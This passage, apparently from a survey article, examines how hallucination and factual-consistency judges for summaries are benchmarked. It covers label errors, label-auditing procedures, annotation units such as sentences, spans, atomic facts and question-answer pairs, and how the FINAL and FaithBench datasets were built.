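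The area under the ROC curve, which needs no cut-off, ranked the checkers in a similar order to the continuous scores on UniSumEval and DiverSumm, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.89. On LongEval, where most summaries contain errors, the rank correlation was −0.09. It was −0.18 on the Ramprasad set, but the experts who labelled that set hardly agreed with each other (kappas of 0.17 and 0.11), so rankings on it are not very reliable.

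Zhong and Litman conclude that continuous scores are more informative for long summaries unless the dataset is heavily skewed. That seems right for comparing checkers, since a yes/no label ignores how many sentences are wrong. But the continuous score is the same as the mean, so someone who needs to know whether a summary is free of errors also needs the strict label.

Judges that did well on individual sentences also didn't always do well on whole summaries. Their sentence and summary rankings agreed well on LongEval and UniSumEval (rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.72) but not on DiverSumm (−0.11). On DiverSumm, a version of the fact-checking model Bespoke-MiniCheck ranked second of eleven on sentences but last on summaries, where its area under the curve was 60.8%.

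The checker came last partly because DiverSumm pools government reports with scientific papers. It scored 77.6% on the reports alone and 72.8% on the papers alone. A checker can rank summaries well within each type but score one type systematically higher than the other, which lowers the pooled figure. It's worth calculating results for each document type before drawing conclusions from a pooled ranking.

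False alarms were a serious problem. Annotators had marked 392 of the 5,299 sentences in UniSumEval as inconsistent, but the three checkers that Zhong and Litman examined flagged 904, 1,129 and 1,179. FineSurE, which prompts a language model to check each sentence, flagged 1,129. Its recall for each type of error implies that it found about 285 of the 392, giving an overall recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.25. It would also have wrongly flagged about 17% of the consistent sentences. If those mistakes were independent, it would reject 61% of error-free summaries with five sentences.

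GPT-4o's correlation with the continuous score fell from 0.54 on summaries by older systems to 0.02 on summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. On these newer summaries, a group of checkers including GPT-4o and Gemini correctly passed about 97% of consistent sentences, compared with 68% for older fact-checking models, but caught only about 7% of the sentences that added information from outside the source. All of these models are now old, so the numbers may not hold for current judges.

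Some of the false alarms were label errors, too. Zhong and Litman inspected the 200 DiverSumm sentences that the checkers most often got wrong. Annotators had marked 177 of these sentences as free of errors, but many of those labels were doubtful. One of the 177 sentences broke off after the words "the implications of".

### How wrong labels change a ranking

Wrong labels matter most when they change which judge scores higher. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two experts relabelled the example without seeing either. They found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of each dataset's examples, including 17% of those from Maynez and colleagues' BBC summaries. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found errors in 128 of 500 summaries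 labelled consistent in the DeFacto dataset.

After experts corrected the labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine models, and its area under the ROC curve went from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth. These shifts probably overstate how much the label errors had distorted the results, because the experts only saw examples where the language models disagreed with the label. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the models' answer, and GPT-4 was one of those models.

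Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, avoided this by leaving the four models that flagged doubtful labels out of the ranking. They started with 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and narrowed them to 344 for human review. Of these, 117 had wrong labels, 159 were ambiguous, and the models were wrong on the other 68. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, the fact-checking model MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth of nine.

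The corrections also changed labels in both directions. In the AggreFact-CNN sample, the number of supported items rose from 47 to 62, so at least 15 items had been wrongly marked as unsupported. A review of only the summaries that passed, like the one in *Averaging Bias*, can't find these mistakes.

Researchers don't always check the labels before they rank judges. *Verify with Caution* (2025), for example, assumes that the labels in LLM-AggreFact are highly accurate and leaves testing that assumption to later work. AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-Other both come from LLM-AggreFact.

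### A procedure for auditing labels

The following steps combine the better parts of these studies.

1. **Trace how each label came about.** Find out whether annotators rated whole summaries, labelled sentences or marked words, or whether someone assigned the labels without reading the summaries. If finer annotations exist, get them and recalculate the label with the strict rule.

2. **Decide how to treat unclear cases.** Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, use the example of a golfer who, in the source, wore a green jacket and, in the summary, won the Masters Tournament. Only a reader who knows golf can connect the two. About 9% of the model-written sentences they annotated depended on outside knowledge in this way. Give these cases a label of their own, so that annotators don't have to guess.

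3. **Choose the summaries to review.** Have several judges check every summary, and select those where they disagree with the label, whether it is "consistent" or "inconsistent". Don't use judges that will appear in the ranking. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), an audit of two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, recommends testing the flagging model on a small calibration set first.

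4. **Add a random sample of the rest.** The judges may share a blind spot with the original annotators, and nothing else in the audit would reveal it. If 100 randomly chosen unflagged labels all turn out to be correct, the error rate among unflagged labels is probably below 3%.

5. **Relabel by sentence, with two annotators working independently.** Hide the original label and the judges' answers, and mix flagged summaries with unflagged ones. Have the annotators discuss their disagreements afterwards. In the audit by Nahum and colleagues, discussion raised the experts' kappa from 0.49 to 0.85. Reviewing an item took about four minutes in the study by Seo and colleagues, so 344 items would take each annotator around 23 hours.

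6. **Recalculate the labels and rank the judges again.** Take the minimum of the new sentence labels, set the unclear summaries aside, and report how many labels changed in each direction. Then compare the ranking with the one from the original labels. If two judges swap places, the original labels were not accurate enough to choose between them.

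## Choosing a unit for recording errors

Annotators can correct a whole-summary label by checking every sentence. To test whether a judge can locate errors, they also need to record what is wrong within a sentence, in a form that testers can compare with the judge's output. They can mark sentences, names or other words; label short statements or question-answer pairs; or describe each error in their own words. The same summary can appear to contain one error or five, depending on the unit they choose.

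Peisakhovsky and colleagues compare several of these units on one example. In the source, Philips has sold more than 250,000 units on Amazon, which attracts the attention of the authorities. The police investigate Philips for a month and conclude that it can carry on without restrictions. The summary begins "Following a record number of sales" and reports that "Amazon was investigated for a month". It then adds that the police ordered the company "to cease operations". This makes three errors:

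- The source doesn't call the sales a record.
- The police investigated Philips, not Amazon.
- They let the company continue instead of shutting it down.

The length of the investigation is correct.

### Sentences and clauses

Sentences are the easiest unit to produce, because software can split a summary into sentences with few mistakes and the annotator only has to label each one. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) prompts a language model to put each sentence into one of nine categories: seven types of factual error, "other error" and "no error". A summary's faithfulness score is the share of its sentences without an error.

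The Philips summary is a single sentence, so it scores 0, as it would with only one error. The sentence also gets only one category, although the record is out-of-context information, the company is an entity error and the order is a predicate error. Two annotators could therefore choose different categories and both be right. On FRANK, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 86.4% at detecting sentences with errors, but its average accuracy at naming the type of error was 42.2%, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

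Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) found in *LongEval* that sentences in long summaries held too much information for one label, so they also split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation. This would cut the Philips summary into three pieces that each happen to contain one error. Three annotators labelled every piece of 120 long summaries, and the researchers compared the resulting scores with ratings of whole summaries.

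When annotators judged each clause instead of rating the whole summary, the standard deviation between them on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical articles. Part of this drop occurs because an average of many yes/no answers varies less than a single overall rating, even if the annotators disagree about which clauses are wrong. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order, so the finer labels made the comparison more precise without changing its result.

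Krishna and colleagues also found that labelling a random half of the clauses gave much the same ranking of summaries as labelling all of them (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.89). This saves work when comparing summarisers, but it doesn't work for testing a judge's list of errors, because real errors that the judge reports in unlabelled clauses would count as false positives and lower its precision.

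### Entities and spans

An entity is a name, date, number or similar item. Software can find entities automatically, and an annotator then marks each one as right or wrong. In the Philips summary, an annotator marking entities can record that "Amazon" is wrong but not that "record" and "cease operations" are. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) reports that in three sets of news summaries, 24.5–28.9% of the words that annotators had marked as wrong were outside both named entities and noun phrases, so marking named entities alone would miss even more.

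Spans remove this restriction because annotators can highlight any words, but they may highlight different words for the same error. For the first Philips error, Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that "record number of sales", "record number" and "record" are equally reasonable choices. A span also doesn't show what is wrong with the words. Someone who sees "ordered by the police to cease operations" highlighted might think a court gave the order instead of the police, when in fact nobody did.

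Annotators' agreement on spans is often low. In CLIFF, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) was 0.35 for individual words. Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026), in *Enoki*, had two people highlight errors in 100 long answers to questions and measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 for individual characters. They also compared an automatic pipeline with the agreed human annotation. The pipeline's F1 was 0.87 for finding the sentences with errors but 0.57 for finding the exact spans. Some of that gap may arise because people also disagree about where an error starts and ends, which is a problem for any score based on span overlap.

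### Atomic facts

A language model rewrites the summary as atomic facts, which are short statements, and an annotator or judge checks each one, as in the FActScore pipeline. The Philips summary yields several, including "Amazon was investigated", "The investigation lasted a month" and "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations". Only the second of these three is correct.

Atomic facts separate the correct duration from the incorrect company, which a sentence label can't do. But the statement about the order has both the wrong company and the wrong action, and the label "unsupported" doesn't show which one the annotator noticed. The wrong company also appears in several statements, so the number of false facts depends partly on how often the name recurs. If someone corrected the record and the order but left "Amazon" in place, the summary would have one error but at least two false facts,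 one about who was investigated and one about who was allowed to continue.

People also disagree about what counts as one fact. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) gives the example "The dog was brown and very tall", which could be one fact or two. The researchers wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents into facts and revised them several times. Agreement still varied widely between people, between language models, and between people and models. The annotators differed over how to split conditions and lists and whether each fact should repeat the context it depends on. Only three documents had two human annotators, so the study is weak evidence of how common such disagreements are among people.

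It is hard to decide how much context each unit should include. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. "France has a population of 64.5 million" leaves out conditions that a checker needs, but a single statement that includes them all is false even if only the year is wrong. TriQua keeps the conditions attached to a core statement but scores each one separately, so a wrong year counts as one wrong unit out of three instead of making the whole claim false.

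Liu and colleagues tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. TriQua's scores were closer to the human scores than those of two other methods with each of five language models, but the gains were small. With the largest Qwen model, TriQua's average error was 0.082, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for the other two methods. Each human score was the share of atomic facts that were supported, which probably favours methods that count small units.

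Splitting text into atomic facts can also leave information out. Rykov and colleagues point out that a checker can't recover a fact that this first step omitted. *DecMetrics* (2025) tests for omissions by having a language model estimate whether the atomic facts together support the whole original text. If they don't, some information is probably missing.

Atomic facts can also help locate the exact words that are wrong. The Enoki system builds up each statement piece by piece and checks each addition. Suppose the source mentions only that a mushroom grows in China, but the answer has "northern China". The system first checks "China", which passes, and then "northern China", which fails, so it marks only "northern". On one set of answers to questions, Enoki's best version had a span F1 of 71, compared with 39 for GPT-5.2 prompted to find spans directly. However, the measure gave credit for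 a short mark anywhere inside a human highlight, which favours a system that marks very few words. On another dataset, RAGTruth, a model trained to mark spans directly did slightly better than any version of Enoki.

### Question-answer pairs

Older question-answering methods compare answers from the summary and the source, as in the indirect set-up of Fu and colleagues. If the answers differ, the method marks the summary's answer as the error. Kamoi and colleagues found that this often marks the wrong words, because the question may itself contain an error. In their example, someone has collected matchbox labels, and the summary adds an invented "for the past 15 years". The question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" has no answer in the source, so the method marks "matchbox labels" as the error, although those words are correct.

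On CLIFF's summaries of BBC articles, 93.1% of the questions that QAFactEval generated from inconsistent summaries repeated an extrinsic error. This repetition does not harm a yes/no verdict, because the summary is inconsistent anyway. But the two methods tested were worse at finding the error than a crude rule that flags nouns, numbers, adjectives and pronouns missing from the source.

Human-written questions didn't solve the problem. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries, and no single length did better than automatically generated ones. Long questions tended to repeat the summary's errors, while short ones such as "Where was there heavy rain?" could have several correct answers in the source.

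### QASemConsistency

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, designed a method called QASemConsistency that removes most of the detail from the questions. It draws on neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory in which a sentence describes an event and each participant or circumstance is a separate statement about that event. For "Mary bought a book yesterday", the logical form is

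∃e (Buying(e) ∧ Agent(e, Mary) ∧ Theme(e, Book) ∧ Time(e, Yesterday)).

The sentence "Mary bought a book yesterday" identifies the buyer, the item, and the time. QASemConsistency turns each part into a question and answer: "Who bought something?" (Mary), "What did someone buy?" (a book), and "When did someone buy something?" (yesterday).

If Mary bought the book last week, only the third pair is wrong. The questions use words like "someone" and "something" so that an error in one part doesn't affect the other questions. Each pair links a predicate, here the verb "bought", to one of its arguments. A trained parser produces the pairs for verbs and for nouns that describe events, such as "examination". Gemini 2.0 Flash adds pairs for statements such as "John is a musician".

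Annotators first check whether each answer appears in the source or follows from it. If a summary mentions a woman and the source doesn't, the question-answer pair "Who died? A woman" is automatically unsupported, as is every other pair with that answer. They then judge the remaining pairs. Checking answers first saves work and separates extrinsic errors from intrinsic ones. Annotators may use common knowledge to interpret the source but not to replace it. A source about boiling water spilling on Max's hand supports the claim that very hot water spilled on it, but not the general claim that water boils at 100 degrees.

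Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. Subbiah and colleagues had found that Mechanical Turk workers passed almost every story summary, but Cattan and colleagues trained theirs with detailed instructions and personal feedback. The table gives the size of the dataset, the workers' agreement and the balanced accuracy of three models on the test half of the data.

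| Texts | Number of texts | Pairs | Fleiss' kappa | MiniCheck | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 74 | 693 | 0.72 | 70.4% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Biographies | 36 | 1,109 | 0.78 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Search engine answers | 41 | 1,296 | 0.67 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 79.2% |

The agreement on news summaries is twice the 0.35 that CLIFF's annotators reached on individual words. The comparison makes the pairs look somewhat better than they are, because the parser had already set each unit's boundaries and an annotator had removed nonsensical pairs. But this is also an advantage of the method, since annotators don't have to make decisions on which they would otherwise differ.

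The small units also helped people notice errors. The workers found unsupported pairs in 10 of the 74 news summaries although CLIFF's annotators had marked no errors in those 10. Cattan and colleagues reviewed them and concluded that seven contained errors, two were open to interpretation and one was the workers' mistake. In one summary, the United States suspended talks meant "to try to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, but in the source the talks were meant to sustain an existing one.

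For 27% of predicates, some pairs were supported and others were not, so a single label for the whole event would have hidden either correct information or an error.

GPT-4o was the best of the nine models tested, but it is now old, so its results are weak evidence about current judges. MiniCheck, with only 770 million parameters, did nearly as well as some much larger models. Gemma 2 9B became 3.3 to 6.3 points less accurate when Cattan and colleagues turned the question-answer pairs into ordinary sentences. They suggest that the question format makes the relation clearer, but a small model did the rewriting and may have introduced mistakes.

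### The measles summary

Cattan and colleagues illustrate the effect of the choice of unit with a news article about a man who had measles when he died. Tests had not established whether measles killed him, and an inquest was due to open the following Tuesday. According to the summary, the man "died of measles", the inquest has already opened, and the post-mortem failed to establish how he caught the disease.

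QASemConsistency divides this summary into twelve question-answer pairs, of which seven are supported, for a score of 7/12. Atomic facts and an older question-answering method both give 1/5. The difference comes from statements such as "The man died of measles", which count as entirely wrong although the man did die. QASemConsistency separates "Who died? A man", which is supported, from "How someone died? from measles", which is not.

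But the higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. The summary has three errors, in the cause of death, the purpose of the examination and the date of the inquest. They produce five unsupported pairs, because the purpose of the examination appears in three of them. One of the pairs marked as supported is "Who was examined? A man who died of measles", which repeats the unsupported cause of death in its answer. Even with units this small, one error can be counted several times, and a unit can mix correct and incorrect information.

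Comparing the scores with people's preferences gives better evidence. Annotators saw two summaries of the same article and rated which was more consistent and by how much. For 37 pairs of news summaries, the difference in QASemConsistency scores correlated with these ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.11 for CLIFF's word marks and 0.20 for the older question-answering method. QASemConsistency's correlation fell to 0.54 when GPT-4o's labels replaced the human ones. All the methods did well on 16 pairs of biographies, but that sample was too small to distinguish them.

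### Error descriptions

Peisakhovsky and colleagues instead have annotators write a short description of each error. For the Philips summary, the annotators explain in separate descriptions that the source never calls the sales a record, that the police investigated Philips, and that the company could continue operating. Each error appears once, with the reason it is wrong.

Descriptions can also cover errors that have no obvious place in the text. Cattan and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats "John missed the train and arrived late" as equivalent to "John arrived late and missed the train", although the order suggests a different cause. An annotator writing a description can say that the summary reverses cause and effect.

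This freedom requires rules, because people tend to combine several errors in one comment. Annotators on FINAL had to make each description understandable by itself, name exactly what was wrong, and leave out anything that was merely missing from the summary. In one case, a summary added the first names of two footballers, and the original annotator wrote one comment about both, which FINAL records as two errors. Another annotator could reasonably have kept them as one error, and a judge that wrote a single description covering both names would then have a recall of 1 instead of 0.5.

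### Question-answer pairs or descriptions

Peisakhovsky and colleagues object that question-answer pairs can be vague. Their version of the Philips example includes "When was someone investigated? Following Amazon's record number of sales". If an annotator marks this as unsupported, the problem could be the timing, the company or the record. They caused part of this vagueness by adding "Amazon's", since the summary doesn't say whose sales they were. But a more careful answer, "Following a record number of sales", would still combine correct timing with an unsupported claim of a record.

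Cattan and colleagues identify the same weakness in their own method. If a source mentions John's red car and the summary says "John's blue car was damaged", their method produces the question-answer pair "What was damaged? John's blue car", which doesn't separate the colour from the damage. The objection is therefore valid for adjectives and long answers, but it is much weaker for pairs such as "Who was investigated? Amazon", which identify the error as precisely as a description does.

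The parser is a more serious limitation. Its F1 was 75.9 on verbs and 72.4 on nouns, even with a lenient rule for matching answers. From a sentence about militants, it produced the question "Where did someone militantise?" In another case, it gave the house where a man was found dead as the place of someone else's arrest. Annotators can remove such pairs, and checking 500 took less than an hour, but this doesn't add the pairs the parser missed. If no pair covers an error, a judge's score is the same whether or not it finds the error.

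Descriptions avoid this problem but are harder to score. Each question-answer pair has a fixed label, so a program can compare that label with the judge's answer. Two descriptions of the same error may share no important words, so another language model has to check whether they match, and its mistakes affect the result. Descriptions can also be vague. For example, "The police did not order Amazon to close" could refer to the wrong company, the wrong action or both. A list of errors also contains no correct statements, so it can be used to calculate precision and recall but not balanced accuracy or the share of information that is supported.

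Descriptions are the better choice for testing a judge that writes its own list of errors, because each error gets one description and no parser is needed. Question-answer pairs would still help annotators prepare the descriptions, since they make annotators check details they might otherwise skip. The annotators could go through the pairs, reread the summary for anything the parser missed, and write one description per error, quoting the faulty words. This would take longer than using either method alone, but the quotes would make the descriptions easier to match with the judge's list.

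### Matching the unit to the purpose

For screening, locating the exact words in error matters little, and Rykov and colleagues found that checking whole sentences directly could be competitive with splitting them into facts. Correction requires showing the next person or model what to change. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes RAG-HAT, a system that reduced unsupported claims by passing highlighted spans to a second, usually stronger, model for correction. A description of each error would also give that model the reason for the change.

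Spans are convenient for training because they give every word a label. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that, in experiments with RAGTruth's word-level annotations, models trained on such data could detect hallucinations much better than models that were only prompted.

| Purpose | Suitable unit | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
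| Screening out bad summaries | Sentence | Quick to produce and label | Hides the number of errors |
| Correcting a summary | Description with the faulty words quoted | Shows what to change and why | Slow to write |
| Comparing summarisers | Clause or question-answer pair | Shows how much of each summary is supported | Can count one error several times |
| Training an error detector | Span | Gives every word a label | Annotators choose different boundaries |
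| Testing a judge's list of errors | Description | Counts each error once | Needs another judge to match the lists |

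## Annotating every error in a summary

A gold list of error descriptions should be as complete as possible. Peisakhovsky and colleagues point out that when the list omits an error, the scoring counts it as a false alarm if a judge finds it and does not penalize a judge that overlooks it.

One error missing from the gold list can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose the list for the bridge summary includes the three years of work but not the two invented deaths. Judge A reports both errors, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. Judge C reports only the three years and gets a perfect score. With the complete list, Judge A would get the perfect score and Judge C's F1 would be 0.67.

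Testers know where the errors are in a benchmark with inserted errors, but someone has to find the errors in an ordinary summary. The construction of Peisakhovsky and colleagues' FINAL benchmark shows how much work this takes.

### DeFacto

FINAL builds on DeFacto, a dataset that Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) collected for *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* to study how human feedback can help models correct summaries. DeFacto contains 2,561 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles written by PEGASUS, a model from 2020. FINAL therefore tests judges on the mistakes of a summariser that is now very old.

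Mechanical Turk workers decided whether each summary was consistent with its source, explained their decision, and chose a source sentence as evidence. If they found an error, they also wrote an instruction for correcting it and edited the summary. In one example, PEGASUS wrote that a disputed scene of snakes chasing an iguana was from *Planet Earth II*. The worker explained that this name was not in the source and deleted it from the summary.

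The workers found errors in 71.1% of the summaries. Most summaries had only one annotator, but Liu and colleagues collected two more annotations for 100 of them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether a summary contained any error and only 0.19 on whether it contained an intrinsic one, so a single worker probably missed many intrinsic errors. Missed errors matter more for testing a judge than for training a model to correct summaries, where fixing one of two errors is still an improvement.

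### Splitting explanations into single errors

Peisakhovsky and colleagues randomly sampled 1,150 summaries labelled inconsistent in DeFacto and 500 labelled consistent. They rewrote the workers' explanations by hand so that each description covered one error. To measure how much work this took, they analysed 400 of the inconsistent summaries, which gave 655 items.

| Operation | Items | Example |
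|---|---|---|
| Keep as it is | 161 | An explanation that already describes a single error, like the one about *Planet Earth II* |
| Extract errors from a list | 319 | One explanation objected to a suspect's age, a victim's job and the location of a shooting, which became three errors |
| Clarify a vague explanation | 53 | An objection to the information about Northern Ireland became a statement that the source names no location |
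| Remove irrelevant information | 37 | An explanation confirmed that police had arrested two men before objecting that the source mentions no stabbing |
| Split a merged error | 24 | The comment about the two footballers' first names became two errors |
| Discard the summary | 23 | The worker had written that the summary of a crime report was entirely made up |
| Remove a wrong objection | 21 | A worker had objected to "the past decade", although the dates in the source support it |
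| Add an error | 17 | An explanation ended in "etc." and left out an unsupported nationality |

About 25% of the items were usable as they stood, and 49% only needed extracting from a longer explanation. The other 27% needed harder changes.

The researchers discarded 64 summaries that were almost entirely fabricated, because listing their individual errors would have been pointless. This is reasonable for a localisation test, but it means FINAL can't show how judges handle the worst summaries.

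### Adding errors that people had missed

While rewriting the explanations, the researchers noticed that DeFacto's workers had missed many errors, so they had GPT-4o search the summaries for more. They told the model that the summary was inconsistent and asked it to give the shortest unsupported stretch of words and a brief description for each error. They wanted many candidates, even if some were false, and people then accepted or rejected each one.

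| Stage | Inconsistent summaries | Consistent summaries | Total | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from DeFacto | 1,150 | 500 | 1,650 | – |
| After rewriting explanations | 1,086 | 500 | 1,586 | 1,627 |
| After reviewing GPT-4o's candidates | 1,121 | 284 | 1,405 | 2,131 |

The number of errors rose by 31%, and 128 of the 500 "consistent" summaries contained at least one. The researchers also removed 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a candidate was an error. One of these summaries said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had "left" the International Space Station, while the source said that "the time came for his departure". Another called an accident "serious", while the source said only that the injured needed hospital treatment. About 80% of the remaining summaries are inconsistent.

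To check the review, two annotators independently judged GPT-4o's candidate errors for 150 examples. They agreed in 88% of cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.73), which is good agreement on whether a proposed error is real. This doesn't show whether two people would find the same errors without suggestions, which is the harder part of the task.

### One annotator, who is also a researcher

Apart from those 150 examples, each summary in FINAL had one annotator. Peisakhovsky and colleagues say that this let them balance quality with coverage. But if annotators disagree on 12% of the candidates, many entries in the gold list depend on who reviewed the summary. Such random mistakes lower every judge's score and make small differences between judges less reliable.

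All the annotators were authors of the paper. They argue that the task is too difficult for crowdworkers, and the many faults in DeFacto support this. But a small group that wrote the rules together may interpret them the same way and still differ from other careful readers. The kappa of 0.73 can't detect such a difference, because both annotators came from the group. A few outside annotators would have been a useful check.

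### Candidates from a model in the test

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as one of their four judges and used it to match the judges' answers with the gold list. Its suggestions had added a net 504 errors to that list, equal to 24% of the final total. GPT-4o's recall goes up if it finds one of these errors again during the test. But if Claude 3.5 Sonnet finds an error that both GPT-4o and the DeFacto workers missed, that counts as a false alarm.

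The researchers defend the method by pointing out that people filtered the candidates. They also thought more human annotation was unlikely to uncover many new errors, since people had already annotated DeFacto. They acknowledge that some errors may still be missing, but don't discuss the possible advantage to GPT-4o. Filtering its suggestions can remove false ones but can't add errors that GPT-4o missed.

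Reviewers may also accept too many suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions from an LLM and some without. The suggestions didn't save time, but they raised the models' measured scores. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of workers who had no suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had first seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen its suggestions.

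The effect in FINAL is probably much smaller. Whether an excerpt is about "trust" or "resilience" is largely a matter of interpretation, while a factual error can often be checked against a particular sentence in the source. Schroeder and colleagues also didn't test experts.

Professional translators in a Google study did better, but they still accepted some false errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked translators to review lists of translation errors and secretly added false ones. Each false error marked one or two words that no one had faulted. On average, the translators left 13% of the false errors unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 25% in English–German ones, though one translator left 79%.

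The same study casts doubt on the assumption that more human annotation would have found few additional errors in DeFacto. When translators reviewed their own earlier annotations, they added errors equal to 30–41% of the number they had first marked. DeFacto's workers made only one pass, so a second would probably have found a good number of additional errors without favouring any model.

Even so, suggestions from a model can improve annotation. In nearly every comparison, translators who started from a model's list agreed more closely with carefully reviewed human annotations than translators who started from nothing. The problem with FINAL is that it used suggestions from only one model and then tested that model.

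Higher agreement between annotators is weaker evidence that a model's suggestions help. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had Mechanical Turk workers decide whether summary sentences contained errors. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28 when the workers saw only highlighted passages from the source, 0.55 when they also saw a model's verdicts, and 0.63 when they saw its reasons too. Agreement may have risen because the workers became more accurate or because they followed the same model. They rejected 19% of the errors the model had flagged, so they didn't accept all its verdicts. But they found errors in only 2.6% of the sentences it had passed, which could mean either that the model missed few errors or that the workers stopped looking for errors in those sentences.

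FINAL's results give some idea of how much it matters that GPT-4o was a source of candidate errors. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.67, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.59, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.57 and Llama 3.1 405B at 0.56. Claude's first place is fairly convincing because any advantage from the choice of source would have gone to GPT-4o. The order of the other three could easily change with a different source. Reporting recall separately for errors from DeFacto and from GPT-4o would help show whether GPT-4o had an advantage.

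### What removing unclear cases does

Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed unclear cases to make the annotation less subjective. This avoids penalising a judge for a defensible answer, but it makes the test easier than real use, where a judge must also assess summaries that people would disagree about.

The 181 removals also affected a larger share of the summaries that DeFacto had labelled consistent. If all 128 newly corrected summaries stayed in the benchmark, 88 of the 500 labelled consistent were removed (18%), compared with 9% of those labelled inconsistent. As a result, FINAL has few consistent summaries, and those that remain are unusually clear. Removing a whole summary over one doubtful candidate also loses any clear errors it contains.

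This step may have given GPT-4o another advantage. The researchers removed summaries because of GPT-4o's doubtful objections, but not because of those that only Claude or Gemini would raise. A summary with an unclear detail that GPT-4o did not mention is still in the benchmark, and a judge that objects to this detail is counted as raising a false alarm.

### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, kept doubtful cases and gave them their own labels. Their benchmark has 750 summaries, written by ten language models from 75 passages. The models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, date from 2023 and 2024, so they are much newer than PEGASUS. Annotators highlighted each suspicious span, usually added a note explaining why, and chose one of three grades:

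- Unwanted: the passage contradicts the span, or the span adds something that is neither supported nor true.
- Benign: the passage doesn't support the span, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- Questionable: people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

Eleven graduate students and engineers, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, annotated the summaries. At least two worked on each summary independently and then discussed their annotations. To measure agreement, Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst grade that an annotator had used in it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted classes, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class and "benign" counted as consistent. Agreement was sometimes as low as 0 before the discussions, so these figures mostly reflect how well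 the annotators could resolve their disagreements.

The main result was that automatic detectors did badly. The best one, a GPT-4o pipeline called RAGAS that splits summaries into claims, had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. GPT-4o prompted directly reached 56.2% at most. Bao and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if its worst grade was "unwanted" or "questionable". They didn't score the detectors against the spans, so the result doesn't show whether any detector could locate an error.

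The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the summaries. They looked for passages where five detectors, including GPT-4o, disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. When detectors disagree on a yes/no question, at least one must be wrong. FaithBench is therefore useful for studying difficult cases, but its scores are a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary summaries.

### What the grades preserve

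Graded spans let testers apply different definitions of an error to the same annotations. In FaithBench, 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an unwanted span, which tied it for third among the ten models. If questionable and benign spans also count, the figure rises to 83% and the model drops to seventh. A publisher who welcomes true background information would care about the first figure, while one who wants only what is in the source would care about the second.

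Removing the doubtful summaries would have hidden this difference and affected some models more than others. The worst grade was "benign" or "questionable" in 35% of Claude's summaries but only 17% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, so the benchmark would have captured much less of how Claude departs from its sources.

Grades also help interpret false alarms. A judge that objects to a questionable span has made a more understandable mistake than one that objects to a statement copied from the source. *SHAM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark that combines several span datasets, merges FaithBench's grades into a single "hallucinated" label. Its scores lose this distinction, but anyone who needs the grades can go back to FaithBench. To recover similar information for FINAL, users would need the summaries it removed and the candidates that caused the doubt.

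The grades are vaguely defined. "Benign" combines whether outside knowledge supports a span with whether readers would welcome it. Ding and colleagues also found cases that annotators had graded wrongly. In one summary, a model wrote that a passage was about the 2014 Man Booker Prize, although the passage gives only the number of years the prize had existed. All the annotators marked this as consistent.

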